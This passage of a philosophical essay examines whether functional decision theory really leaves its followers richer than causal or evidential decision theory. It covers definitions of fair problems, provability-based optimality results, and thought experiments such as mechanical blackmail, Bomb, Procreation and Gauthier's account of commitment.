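| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |

The two large rewards cancel out and leave the $1,000 from the transparent box. FDT agents who know about both rewards therefore take both boxes and do as well as anyone. The mind reader's offer harmed them only when we treated it as a separate problem or when they didn't know about it.

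Demski, in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggests a rule for deciding where a problem begins. He thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls its "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. The construction of the transparent problem includes the forecast and both things you might see, so under this rule they all belong to one problem. Schwarz would not accept the rule as a test of rational choice. Replying to a reader of *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that how you came to be in a situation usually doesn't affect what you should choose. He can agree that Demski's rule identifies which agents will end up rich but deny that it determines what you should do when you see two full boxes.

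### What counts as depending on your behaviour?

Schwarz mainly objects that the definition doesn't say what kind of dependence matters. If it is evidential dependence, he says, EDT will often do better than FDT, and EDT's defenders will say this is the right standard. Causal decision theorists will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which is entirely outside your control.

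As stated, the causal decision theorist's standard is too strict, since it would make even a bet on a coin toss unfair because the toss is outside your control. She can repair it much as we repaired the original definition, by calling a problem fair if everyone has the same chance of each circumstance that they can't causally affect. A bet on a coin meets this standard, but Newcomb's problem doesn't, because one-boxers have a 99% chance of facing a full box and two-boxers have a 1% chance.

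Under this definition, no theory can beat CDT, because when everyone has the same chances and knows what they are, the average winnings from an act exactly equal the value CDT assigns to it. Each side can therefore define fairness so that its own theory can't lose, much as each could choose a comparison class that suited it. Schwarz concludes that we have no independent criterion by which FDT always outperforms its rivals in fair problems. He allows that FDT's followers may do better in many of them on some reading, but he considers that reading peculiar and tailored to FDT.

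MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's defenders can neither define the class of fair problems nor explain why it is interesting. The second objection has a partial answer. A decision theory gives advice about what to choose. If a mind reader pays people for following EDT, no advice about what to choose in that situation would help, so the result is not evidence of whether a theory's advice is good. That is a sensible reason to set the case aside, but a causal decision theorist has the same reason to set Newcomb's problem aside, since she thinks nothing you choose now will help you get the million.

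The restriction also weakens one way of motivating the wealth argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's followers get more of what they want out of life, but people who lose money because of their theory get less of what they want even when the problem is unfair. By excluding losses in unfair problems, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a foreseeable difference in wealth isn't always evidence about which theory is better. Lewis and Joyce said the same, and the dispute is about whether Newcomb's problem is one of the exceptions.

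### A penalty for acting like Fiona

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem that their definition of fairness handles badly. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their typical follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, their typical follower of CDT, might win.

Suppose the players must press a red or a green button. Anyone who presses the same button as the copy gets nothing, and anyone who presses the other button gets $1,000. The copy presses green. If Carl can work out what the copy does, he presses red and gets the $1,000. When Fiona supposes that her decision function outputs "red", she supposes that the copy presses red too, and likewise for green, so both buttons seem worthless to her. She breaks the tie the same way the copy did, presses green, and gets nothing.

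This problem is fair by the definition. Everyone who presses red gets $1,000, whatever theory they follow, so *V* is $1,000 for red and $0 for green. FDT loses its guarantee because Fiona's calculation gives $0 for both red and green. The game also passes the causal decision theorist's test, since the copy presses green for everyone.

| | Do people who act alike average the same? | Does everyone have the same chances? |
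|---|---|---|
| A bet on a fair coin | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone | Yes | No |
| $1,000,000 for following EDT | No | No |
| A predictor who goes by nationality | No | No |
| A penalty for acting like Fiona's copy | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think that to compare her with Carl, we should look at how he does in a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of Carl, which he would lose. This comparison seems right for such a simple game, but they admit that they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

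We could instead exclude every problem that contains a copy of one particular agent, but allow predictors who model whoever is playing. Newcomb's problem would still count as fair, but the rule would exclude some ordinary situations. Suppose 1,000 drivers use the same navigation program, and whichever road it picks is soon jammed. A driver with a different program gets home sooner by avoiding that road. Nobody set out to punish users of the popular program, and anyone choosing a program would want to know that its users get stuck in traffic.

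Randomising helps Fiona only a little. The experimenter can work out how likely the copy is to press each button and give the prize for pressing the least likely one. Fiona then wins at most half the time with two buttons and at most a tenth of the time with ten, while someone who presses the winning button always wins.

The same trick works against any theory, since the experimenter can use a copy of one of its followers. So if a problem is fair whenever people who act alike get the same winnings, no theory does best in every fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a general-purpose theory that matches or beats all its rivals in fair problems, "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized", but this definition rules out such a theory.

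### Searching for a proof that you will get rich

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* had already discussed "decision-determined" problems and whether it is fair for rewards to depend on decisions. More exact results came from treating agents and problems as computer programs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an agent that later work used to study fairness, though the paper doesn't define fairness itself. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that chooses policies. It knows the program that computes the problem's outcome, and that program contains the agent's own.

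The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in that order, it goes through its policies and checks whether "if I choose this policy, I get this outcome" is provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic. It chooses the first policy for which there is a proof.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program and is always right. The agent finds no proof that either choice leads to the best outcome, $1,001,000, because if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor's run of the program also outputs "both" and the opaque box is empty. The agent then finds a proof that taking one box leads to the next best outcome, $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

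This method could easily have gone wrong, because in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the axioms proved that the agent won't take both boxes, they would also prove that if it takes both, it gets $1,001,000. Soares and Fallenstein show that this problem does arise when the method evaluates another program. If a program always outputs "low", the method may conclude that its best option was "medium" when "high" would have been better. The problem doesn't arise when the agent evaluates itself, because a proof that it won't choose some policy would lead it to choose that policy, which would make the proved statement false. They conclude that if the axioms are consistent, the agent finds the best policy whose outcome it can prove.

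The result requires an agent that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do. It also doesn't cover problems that involve chance. The necessary proofs may not exist if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

The agent may do badly even when it can prove everything it needs. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game, which they credit to Slepnev, where a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects it to write 1. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. It is hard to say whether the game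 is fair, because the human is right about what the agent will do but relies on its reputation, and he might have written 5 against an opponent he thought was stubborn.

### What the optimality theorems prove

Later work studied this agent using provability logic, which describes what the axioms of arithmetic can prove about their own proofs. It gives fairness an exact meaning. A problem *P* is "extensional" if any two agents *A* and *B* who do the same thing get the same outcome:

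$$(A\leftrightarrow B)\rightarrow\bigl(P(A)\leftrightarrow P(B)\bigr)$$

Newcomb's problem is extensional if the predictor runs the agent's program, because running it a second time gives the same answer.

The basic theorem is that for each provably extensional problem, we can add some true statement to the axioms so that the UDT agent gets the best outcome any agent could get. The statement can just list what each act leads to. The post *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves the stronger result that the UDT agent does at least as well as a given rival in any such problem if the agent's axioms can prove what the rival does and what it gets.

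To prove this, suppose the rival takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Since the problem is extensional, the agent can prove that it would also get $1,000,000 by taking one box. It searches from the best outcome down, so it either finds this proof or stops earlier at a proof of a better outcome. Its axioms are true, so it gets the outcome it proved it would get. A comment on the post adds that a strong enough assumption that the axioms are consistent removes the need for a special axiom for each problem.

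The copy game is consistent with the theorem, even though the game is extensional and the agent loses it. For any agent with a fixed set of axioms, we can build a game around a copy of that agent, and it will lose. But we can then give the agent stronger axioms, from which it can prove which button the copy presses. The stronger agent wins this game, although it would lose a new one built around a copy of itself. So the theorem guarantees that the agent does well when it knows enough about the problem, but no single version of the agent knows enough about every problem.

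A causal decision theorist can accept the mathematics. She will object to the way someone has written Newcomb's problem as a program. In that program, the agent's output determines both what it takes and what the predictor puts in the box, so "the best outcome any agent could get" means the best result of replacing the agent's program in both places. She would say that when you choose, the box is already full or already empty, and would write a separate program for each case. Both of these programs are extensional too, and in both of them the theorem's agent takes both boxes:

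| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The program that starts with a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The program that starts with an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

The theorem therefore supports one-boxing only if we have already decided that the contents of the box should vary with the choice. A causal decision theorist can use the first program to decide which agent to build before the predictor arrives, just as she can accept Greene's experiment on theories, but she won't use it to decide which boxes to take.

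The theorem also covers fewer predictors than it seems to. Suppose a predictor tries to prove what you will do instead of running your program. In one game, she pays you if she can prove that you will press red, and in another, she pays if she can prove that you will press green. Always pressing red wins the first game and always pressing green wins the second, but no agent that chooses by checking what is provable, as the UDT agent does, can win both.

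If the predictor's axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything, so every search for a proof would succeed and the agent would press the same button in both games. If she could prove that the agent presses red in one game and green in the other, she could therefore also prove that her axioms are consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

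These two games aren't extensional, because two agents can press the same button even though only one of them provably does so. The predictor rewards agents for being easy to predict as well as for pressing the right button. The psychologist did the same, being better at predicting principled one-boxers than whimsical ones. A human predictor can't run your mind as a program, so she has to forecast your choice by reasoning about you, as the predictor in these games does. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply to her.

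## Does functional decision theory really leave its followers richer?

Since the optimality theorem doesn't cover predictors who only reason about you, FDT's defenders have to argue case by case. Critics respond with cases where a follower of FDT can see that one option is worse for her and takes it anyway. The transparent Newcomb problem is a mild example, because she gives up $1,000 but still gets $1 million. In the critics' other cases she gives up much more.

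### Refusing to pay with the letter in your hand

Yudkowsky and Soares take the mechanical blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both of you, and she has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of you. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and it will publish the information unless you pay $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts you would pay on receiving her letter. You receive the letter. Should you pay?

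CDT and EDT both tell you to pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. FDT tells you to refuse, because the blackmailer predicts what your decision function will output and sends the letter only if the output is "pay". If she predicts perfectly, FDT's followers never get the letter and lose nothing, while followers of CDT and EDT lose $1,000.

Now suppose she sometimes makes mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that she threatens someone who would refuse, and assume that she never overlooks anyone who would pay. The average losses are

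$$\text{pay: } \$1{,}000 \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } e\times\$1{,}000{,}000$$

FDT therefore recommends refusing when *e* is below 0.1%, even if you are holding the letter and know that she has made a mistake about you. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% chance of error, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They add that a follower of FDT would pay if the chance were 0.011%, but they presumably meant 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

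Suppose each theory has 100,000 followers and the chance of error is 0.09%. All of CDT's followers get a letter and pay $1,000, losing $100 million in total. Only 90 of FDT's followers get a letter, but they refuse to pay and lose $1 million each, or $90 million in total. FDT's followers are therefore $100 better off on average, though the 90 who got letters would each have saved $999,000 by paying.

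In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reduces the demand to a single payment of $1 to escape ruin, and says you would be insane to refuse. A reader objects that FDT agents do pay small demands when the blackmailer is fallible. This is partly true, but in general they refuse when *e* is smaller than the demand divided by the harm. If ruin costs you $1,000,000, they refuse to pay $1 only when *e* is below one in a million. Schwarz replies that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and then under FDT you should still accept ruin to save a dollar.

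The blogger Heighn, who has defended FDT in a series of posts, accepts this. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, he says he prefers a one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) chance of losing $1,000,000 to a near-certain loss of $1. He answers the complaint that the blackmailer has already sent the letter by saying that you first make the decision in her brain, when she predicts it. His opponent, omnizoid, doesn't dispute the averages either, but says in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that once you are in the situation, all that matters is the utility you can still get.

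The averages depend on what other people do. The blackmailer gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $1,000,000 for each refuser she threatens. In a town of 50 payers and 50 refusers, she makes $50,000 from the payers, so she loses money on average if her chance of threatening each refuser is above 0.1%. In a town of 99 payers and one refuser, she makes $99,000 from the payers, so she still profits on average if her chance of threatening the refuser by mistake is below 9.9%. If that chance is 5%, the refuser loses $50,000 on average, and under FDT he should pay like everyone else. Refusing works best where refusers are already common enough that blackmailers have to be careful.

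Schwarz also points out that you can get the benefits of refusing without FDT. Someone with enough pride would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than give in, so CDT tells him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. If he values revenge at more than $999,000, he will end up about as rich as an FDT follower. A commenter replies that this conflates goals with strategies, and that we can't evaluate decision theories if we are free to change what the agent wants. This is a fair point about method, since a test of two theories should give their followers the same aims. But it also means that if proud people are rich because blackmailers avoid them, their wealth isn't evidence for FDT.

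### A bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case with a worse outcome than losing money. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your behaviour again. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs you $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She makes a mistake one time in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted you would take Right.

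CDT and EDT tell you to take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take Left. If your decision function outputs "Left", it almost certainly did so in the simulation too, in which case there is no bomb and you save $100. Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Before the predictor does anything, the two policies have these expected losses:

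$$\text{Left: } 10^{-24}\times D \qquad\qquad \text{Right: } \$100$$

(The second figure ignores the tiny chance that she wrongly leaves Left empty for someone who would take Right.) The policy of taking Left has the higher prior expected utility unless *D* is more than $10<sup>26</sup>, which is about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Few people value their lives that highly in practice, since anyone who drives across town to save $100 takes a much greater risk of dying.

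But you choose after the predictor has acted, when you can see the bomb. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act will bring, you should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, since expected utility isn't needed where there is no uncertainty. FDT violates it because FDT is updateless. Under FDT, you still give nearly all the weight to the possibility that Left is empty when you consider taking Left.

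Some will object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that you are certain of whatever you count as your evidence, and that a similar principle could cover cases of near certainty.

MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs may beg the question against FDT, since FDT's defenders reject it, as does anyone who thinks that a selfish hitchhiker should pay the driver after reaching the city. But it is less partisan than the ways of sorting people that favour CDT. Of CDT, EDT and FDT, only FDT violates it. A follower of EDT can accept it and still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she can't see the money.

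In *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022), Heighn thinks Bomb is a point in FDT's favour because, for every trillion trillion followers of FDT who face the predictor, one dies horribly and the rest save $100. This count is correct, and it distinguishes Bomb from the case of the prisoner who pays for a red light. Paying for the light achieves nothing as a policy, since just as many prisoners still face torture. A policy of taking Left does save money for almost everyone who follows it, though not for the person looking at the bomb.

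### Should we score people from the start?

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski applies his measure, prior expected utility, to Bomb. MacAskill's description mentions the predictor's failure rate, which implies that things could have gone differently, and Demski counts all of these possibilities in the score. By this measure, followers of CDT and EDT are the ones who fail. He compares someone who objects that the bomb is plainly there to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds and complains that the bet now looks irrational.

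The gambler example helps explain why a rare disaster doesn't show that a policy was bad. But a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide. For the cases to be alike, he would have to be able to keep his stake after losing, without anyone ever holding it against him. He made a good bet, but he would now be better off not paying. By Demski's measure, he should pay if his willingness to pay got him the odds. A causal decision theorist can agree about the odds and still advise him to keep his money.

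Demski makes the disagreement more precise by removing the predictor. Suppose you know only that Left will burn you and Right will cost you $100. Under CDT and EDT, this is the same problem as Bomb. Under FDT it is very different, and FDT now recommends Right because no prediction depends on your decision function any more. Demski also translates the dispute into game theory, where one can draw a problem as a tree of possible events and choices. FDT picks the best plan for the whole tree. CDT also requires the plan to be the best one from each point you might reach, including the point where you see the bomb.

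If you score a policy from the start, the score depends on which possibilities you include. MacAskill mentions one way for a bomb to get into Left, but a real bomb could get there in other ways. Let *h* be the prior probability that someone puts a bomb in Left regardless of what you will do, and let *D* be the loss from dying. The policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about (*h* + 10<sup>−24</sup>) × *D*. If death is as bad for you as losing $10 million, this is less than $100 only when *h* is below one in 100,000. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) makes the same point without the figures: the slightest doubt about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. So under FDT, almost any real person in this situation should take Right. That may explain some of our horror at taking Left, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates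 that you have no such doubts.

### What does the simulated chooser see?

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, notices that MacAskill leaves out an important detail. MacAskill says that the predictor simulated you, but not whether the simulated you saw a bomb in Left.

Suppose the simulated you saw an empty box. It then took Left, as anyone would, so the predictor should have left the box empty. If you see a bomb, she has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion, and your choice doesn't affect what she predicted. FDT then tells you to take Right, as the other theories do, so the case is no longer an objection to FDT.

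Suppose instead that the simulation saw a bomb. Then when you see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Dai imagines someone who is selfish in that she cares only about whoever is having her present experiences. She reasons that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. The updateless theory can't recommend this, because it ranks whole histories of the world and can't mark one of the people in a history as "me". In effect, it makes her care about her copies. Dai thinks this is a real problem for a theory meant to guide humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values, but less of a problem for artificial agents, which needn't have them.

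*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) gives a version of Bomb that removes the ambiguity. The predictor forecasts what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left, and leaves Left empty if she expects you to take it even then. This also avoids a problem with the note. If the predictor always left a truthful note, someone who did the opposite of whatever it said would prove her wrong every time, so she couldn't have such a low failure rate. When she forecasts only your response to the bomb, such a person never sees one unless she makes a mistake. FDT recommends Left in this version, and MacAskill's objection stands.

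*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that the simulation supports FDT. MacAskill says that a follower of FDT takes Left knowing that she will burn, but the post says she doesn't know this, since she may be the simulation. It compares her to a man who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. The box in front of him holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. According to the post, asking what he should do if the coin landed tails is pointless because he can't tell whether it did, and MacAskill's question about Bomb is pointless for the same reason.

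The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because in Bomb the chance that you are real depends on what you are disposed to do. Suppose you care about the real person even if you are the simulation, and death is again as bad as losing $10 million. If you are disposed to take Right, the simulation and the real person both see a bomb, so there is an even chance that you are real. Choosing Left would then cost $5 million on average, while Right costs $100. If you are disposed to take Left, the real person hardly ever sees a bomb, so you are almost certainly the simulation and choosing Left costs practically nothing. Whichever disposition you have, the choice it leads to looks better. To favour Left, you have to compare the two dispositions from the beginning, as FDT does, and being unsure whether she is a simulation won't persuade a critic who objects to that comparison.

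The defence also fails if there is no simulation. A commenter asks what happens if the predictor analyses your brain instead of running a copy of it. You would then have no particular reason to think you might be a copy, but FDT would still recommend Left if her analysis depends on your decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on doubts about being a copy. They say that a follower of FDT will imagine an empty box "even though she can clearly see that it is full", and will refuse the blackmailer even while holding the letter.

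### Situations that a perfect predictor would rule out

One commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that the situations in which FDT does worse are logically impossible if the predictors are perfect. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never writes to anyone who would refuse, so anyone who receives her letter won't refuse. On this view, we can't fault FDT because its followers would do badly in a situation they can never be in. The commenter adds that if the predictors are merely very good, such situations are possible but rare, and FDT still does better overall.

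Schwarz answers that he always meant his predictors to be fallible, so nothing in his cases is impossible. He grants that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he rejects average performance as the test. The commenter's two points also differ in strength. If a loss is rare rather than impossible, FDT's defenders have to justify it, and they do so by saying that other followers of FDT gained more. This is why MacAskill makes his predictor fallible. A failure rate of one in a trillion trillion is nearly perfect, but it still allows someone to face the bomb.

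### Existing at the price of a miserable life

Schwarz's example, Procreation, has no predictor. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, there is a significant chance that you would never have existed, and you would much rather be miserable than never exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT stays childless, because her choice can't affect whether she was born, and she has a much better life.

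Schwarz gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to you, a miserable life with children 60 and a childless life 100, and that there is a 50% chance that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT then values having children at 60. It values staying childless at only 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, because in half of the cases your father would have stayed childless too and you would not exist. So FDT's followers have children and get 60, while CDT's followers stay childless and get 100.

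A commenter objects that this can't happen. If your father's choice was exactly like yours, his existence must also have depended on his own father's choice, and so on back through the generations. The line has to begin with someone whose existence didn't depend on such a choice. FDT would have told her to remain childless, so none of her descendants would exist. Schwarz answers that you only have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice, which seems enough to save the example. If the first ancestor also thought there was a 50% chance that FDT had settled her father's choice, she would have calculated as you do and had children, even though FDT hadn't settled his choice.

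Another commenter objects that the comparison is unequal, because the follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and no life. Joyce and Wells defend two-boxers in much the same way, saying that they did what they could with worse options. If FDT's defenders use this reply here, they need to explain why two-boxers may not use it in Newcomb's problem. They could say that no CDT follower's father would have acted differently if CDT had given different advice, so the two people don't face the same test.

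Heighn's remedy is to give each person a father who followed the same theory as she does. On the figures above, FDT's followers still get 60. Half of CDT's potential followers are never born, and the other half get 100. CDT's average is therefore 50, which is 10 lower than FDT's, but only if we include people who never existed and count their utility as zero. Among people who exist, CDT's followers are much better off, with 100 compared to 60.

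In a starker example from the debate between omnizoid and Heighn, a predictor creates you only if she expects that you will later cut off your legs for no benefit. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn defends cutting them off because you also make the decision in the predictor's head, and refusing there would stop her from creating you. Here too, FDT's followers do better on average only if the people who were never created count toward everyone else's average and lower it.

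All the cases so far show the same split. In the table, the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of error, death counts as a loss of $10 million, and each person in Procreation has a father who followed the same decision theory as she does.

| | Average over everyone who might have faced the choice | Average over those who do face it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | FDT −$900, CDT −$1,000 | FDT −$1,000,000, CDT −$1,000 |
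| Bomb | FDT almost $0, CDT −$100 | FDT −$10,000,000, CDT −$100 |
| Procreation | FDT 60, CDT 50 | FDT 60, CDT 100 |

In the first two cases, "richer" means richer on average across a group made up almost entirely of people who never got a letter or saw a bomb. These people exist and actually have the money. In Procreation, the average includes people who were never born, and it is much less clear why anyone should care about that average.

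### Alice asks for her money back

A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests a more everyday case, which Schwarz refines. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks him to give $9 back. She can't make him, but she convinces him of the following. Before paying him, she read about FDT and worked out whether it would tell him to return the $9. She concluded that it would, which amused her so much that she paid him $20. Otherwise she would have paid him only $10.

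If Fred follows FDT, he reasons that returning $9 of the $20 Alice paid him leaves him with $11, whereas she would have paid him only $10 if FDT recommended keeping the money. He therefore returns the $9, as she predicted. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20. Alice didn't ask which theory he follows, and she would have paid him the same amount either way.

This case is harder for FDT's defenders to dismiss than the others. Both Freds exist and have $20 in their wallets on Friday, and nobody has made a mistake. No larger group of FDT followers has gains that make up for Fred's loss, because each of them ends up with $11 where a CDT follower would have $20. Alice is also not penalising anyone for resembling an FDT follower. The problem looks fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition, since anyone who keeps the money has $20 and anyone who returns the $9 has $11.

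*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) argues that people who build cases to make FDT fail overlook arguments from symmetry. In the symmetrical version of Alice's case, she reads about CDT and works out that it would tell Fred to keep the money, so she isn't amused and pays him $10, whichever theory he follows. When she asks for $9 back, neither the FDT Fred nor the CDT Fred gives it to her, because neither thinks his decision affects what CDT recommends.

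| | Fred follows FDT | Fred follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Alice read about FDT | $11 | $20 |
| Alice read about CDT | $10 | $10 |

If Alice has read about each Fred's own theory, the Fred who follows FDT ends up $1 richer than the Fred who follows CDT. If she has read about the same theory in both cases, the FDT follower ends up $9 poorer when that theory is FDT and equally rich when it is CDT. The first comparison makes sense if Alice finds out how each dog walker thinks and then reads up on his theory, since his way of deciding then affects what she pays him. If she just happened to pick up a paper on FDT, Fred's way of deciding had no influence on what she paid him, and he is $9 poorer than he would have been as a follower of CDT.

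## Does wealth measure acts, or the kind of agent one is?

The wealth argument compares people who decide in different ways, but someone facing the boxes wants to know what to do. Taking one box could be a mistake even if being the kind of person who takes one box makes you richer. A causal decision theorist who says this can accept that FDT agents end up with more money and deny that this shows anything about how to choose.

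MacAskill defends a view of this kind. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right or wrong, from a decision procedure, a method people use to choose. In chess, a player wins by giving checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would do worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, utilitarians think the right acts are those that produce the most wellbeing, but some people would produce less of it if they became utilitarians, perhaps because their friends would feel used.

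MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares look for the procedure that would earn an agent the most over her life, and then call an act right if it conforms to that procedure. If so, FDT and CDT aren't rivals. The decision theorist Kenny Easwaran similarly says, in the comments on Elias Schmied's blog, that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act.

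A commenter there whom Schmied addresses as "Eliezer", apparently Yudkowsky, rejects this description. He says FDT takes your algorithm as given and compares its possible outputs, rather than comparing different algorithms you might run. This fits FDT's formula, which concerns what to do in your actual situation, so FDT and CDT do contradict each other. But the wealth argument for FDT compares different agents, and its defenders need to explain why the richer agents' acts are rational.

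### Judging acts and characters separately

MacAskill proposes that, whether we are evaluating acts, characters or rules, the right one is the one with the highest expected utility. He calls this global expected utility theory, and global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility as CDT does. Under global CDT, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Other people can often tell what you are like, and your past behaviour may determine whether you get opportunities to cooperate. These are ordinary effects of having a certain character, so they matter under global CDT.

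Suppose Newcomb's predictor reads people's characters a week in advance, and people with a one-boxing character act on it 99% of the time. A hundred such people all find a full box. Ninety-nine leave with $1,000,000, and one slips, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. According to global CDT, all 100 had the best character, but only the one who slipped did the right thing.

MacAskill says it isn't paradoxical to call the act of taking one box irrational and the disposition that led to it rational, because the act and the disposition are different things. That removes the contradiction, but nobody can reliably follow both parts of the advice, since a person who reliably took both boxes wouldn't be disposed to take only one.

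The claim about which character is best must also specify a time, because global CDT ranks characters by their effects, and your character can't affect a forecast that someone has already made. If you will never meet another predictor, it was best to be a one-boxer before the forecast, but it is best to be a two-boxer now. Leaving out the time makes global CDT sound closer to FDT than it is.

### Keeping a commitment that has gone wrong

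This dispute is older than FDT. According to the philosopher David Gauthier, the theory that you should always maximise your own utility is, in a sense, self-defeating. As Stephen Darwall summarises it, people who follow the theory are likely to do worse by its own standard than if they accepted another theory. In prisoner's dilemmas, they would often gain from making agreements, but others will often make agreements only with people whose theory requires them to keep their word.

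Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) went further and argued that keeping your word can itself be rational. In Duncan MacIntosh's summary of the argument, the aim of rational choice is that your life go best. The correct way of deliberating is therefore the one that makes your life go best if you follow it, and it determines which intentions and acts are rational. If you deliberate this way, you need not choose each act by asking directly what would be best for you. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments of this type, which defend acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even when you would now prefer to do something else.

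Gauthier's move from the aim to the correct style of deliberation is close to the second premise of the wealth argument. Derek Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker case, rejected it. He thought it could be rational to make yourself irrational, but that your resulting acts would still be irrational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes disposed to carry out his threats, so that he can enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. She protects herself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, she should keep the coconut and die.

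According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later changed his view. *Assure and Threaten* contains a condition that blocks it. As Mintoff reports in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, the condition is that you should keep a commitment only if you expect your life to go better than if you had never made it. So if the woman on the island would rather be a slave than dead, she should hand over the coconut.

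We can see how far this condition agrees with FDT by supposing that, in each of the earlier cases, you committed in advance to doing what FDT recommends.

| | If you keep the commitment now | If you had never made it | Gauthier's condition | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in the city | −$1,000 | −$990,000 on average | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes full | $1,000,000 | $11,000 on average | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
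| Mechanical blackmail, letter in hand | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb, with the bomb in view | Death | −$100 | Take Right | Take Left |

Gauthier adds that it isn't rational to form an intention that you expect to be irrational to carry out. Someone who accepts this can't commit in advance to defying the blackmailer, and a good predictor will know that. She therefore gets the letter and loses $1,000, whereas a follower of FDT loses $900 on average if the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of error. In Bomb, she pays the $100 that FDT's followers almost always save. So she gets the large gains in the first two cases and gives up about $100 on average in each of the others, but she never has to ruin herself over a commitment that has already failed. One can therefore tie the rationality of acts to the benefits of dispositions without going as far as FDT.

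The condition applies only if you have made a commitment, and someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when she sees the boxes hasn't made one. The philosopher Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory avoids this limitation. As a commenter on Schmied's blog explains it, you imagine an ideally rational agent at a "critical point" in the past, with the information you had then. You act on the disposition she would have adopted, even if the question never occurred to you at the time.

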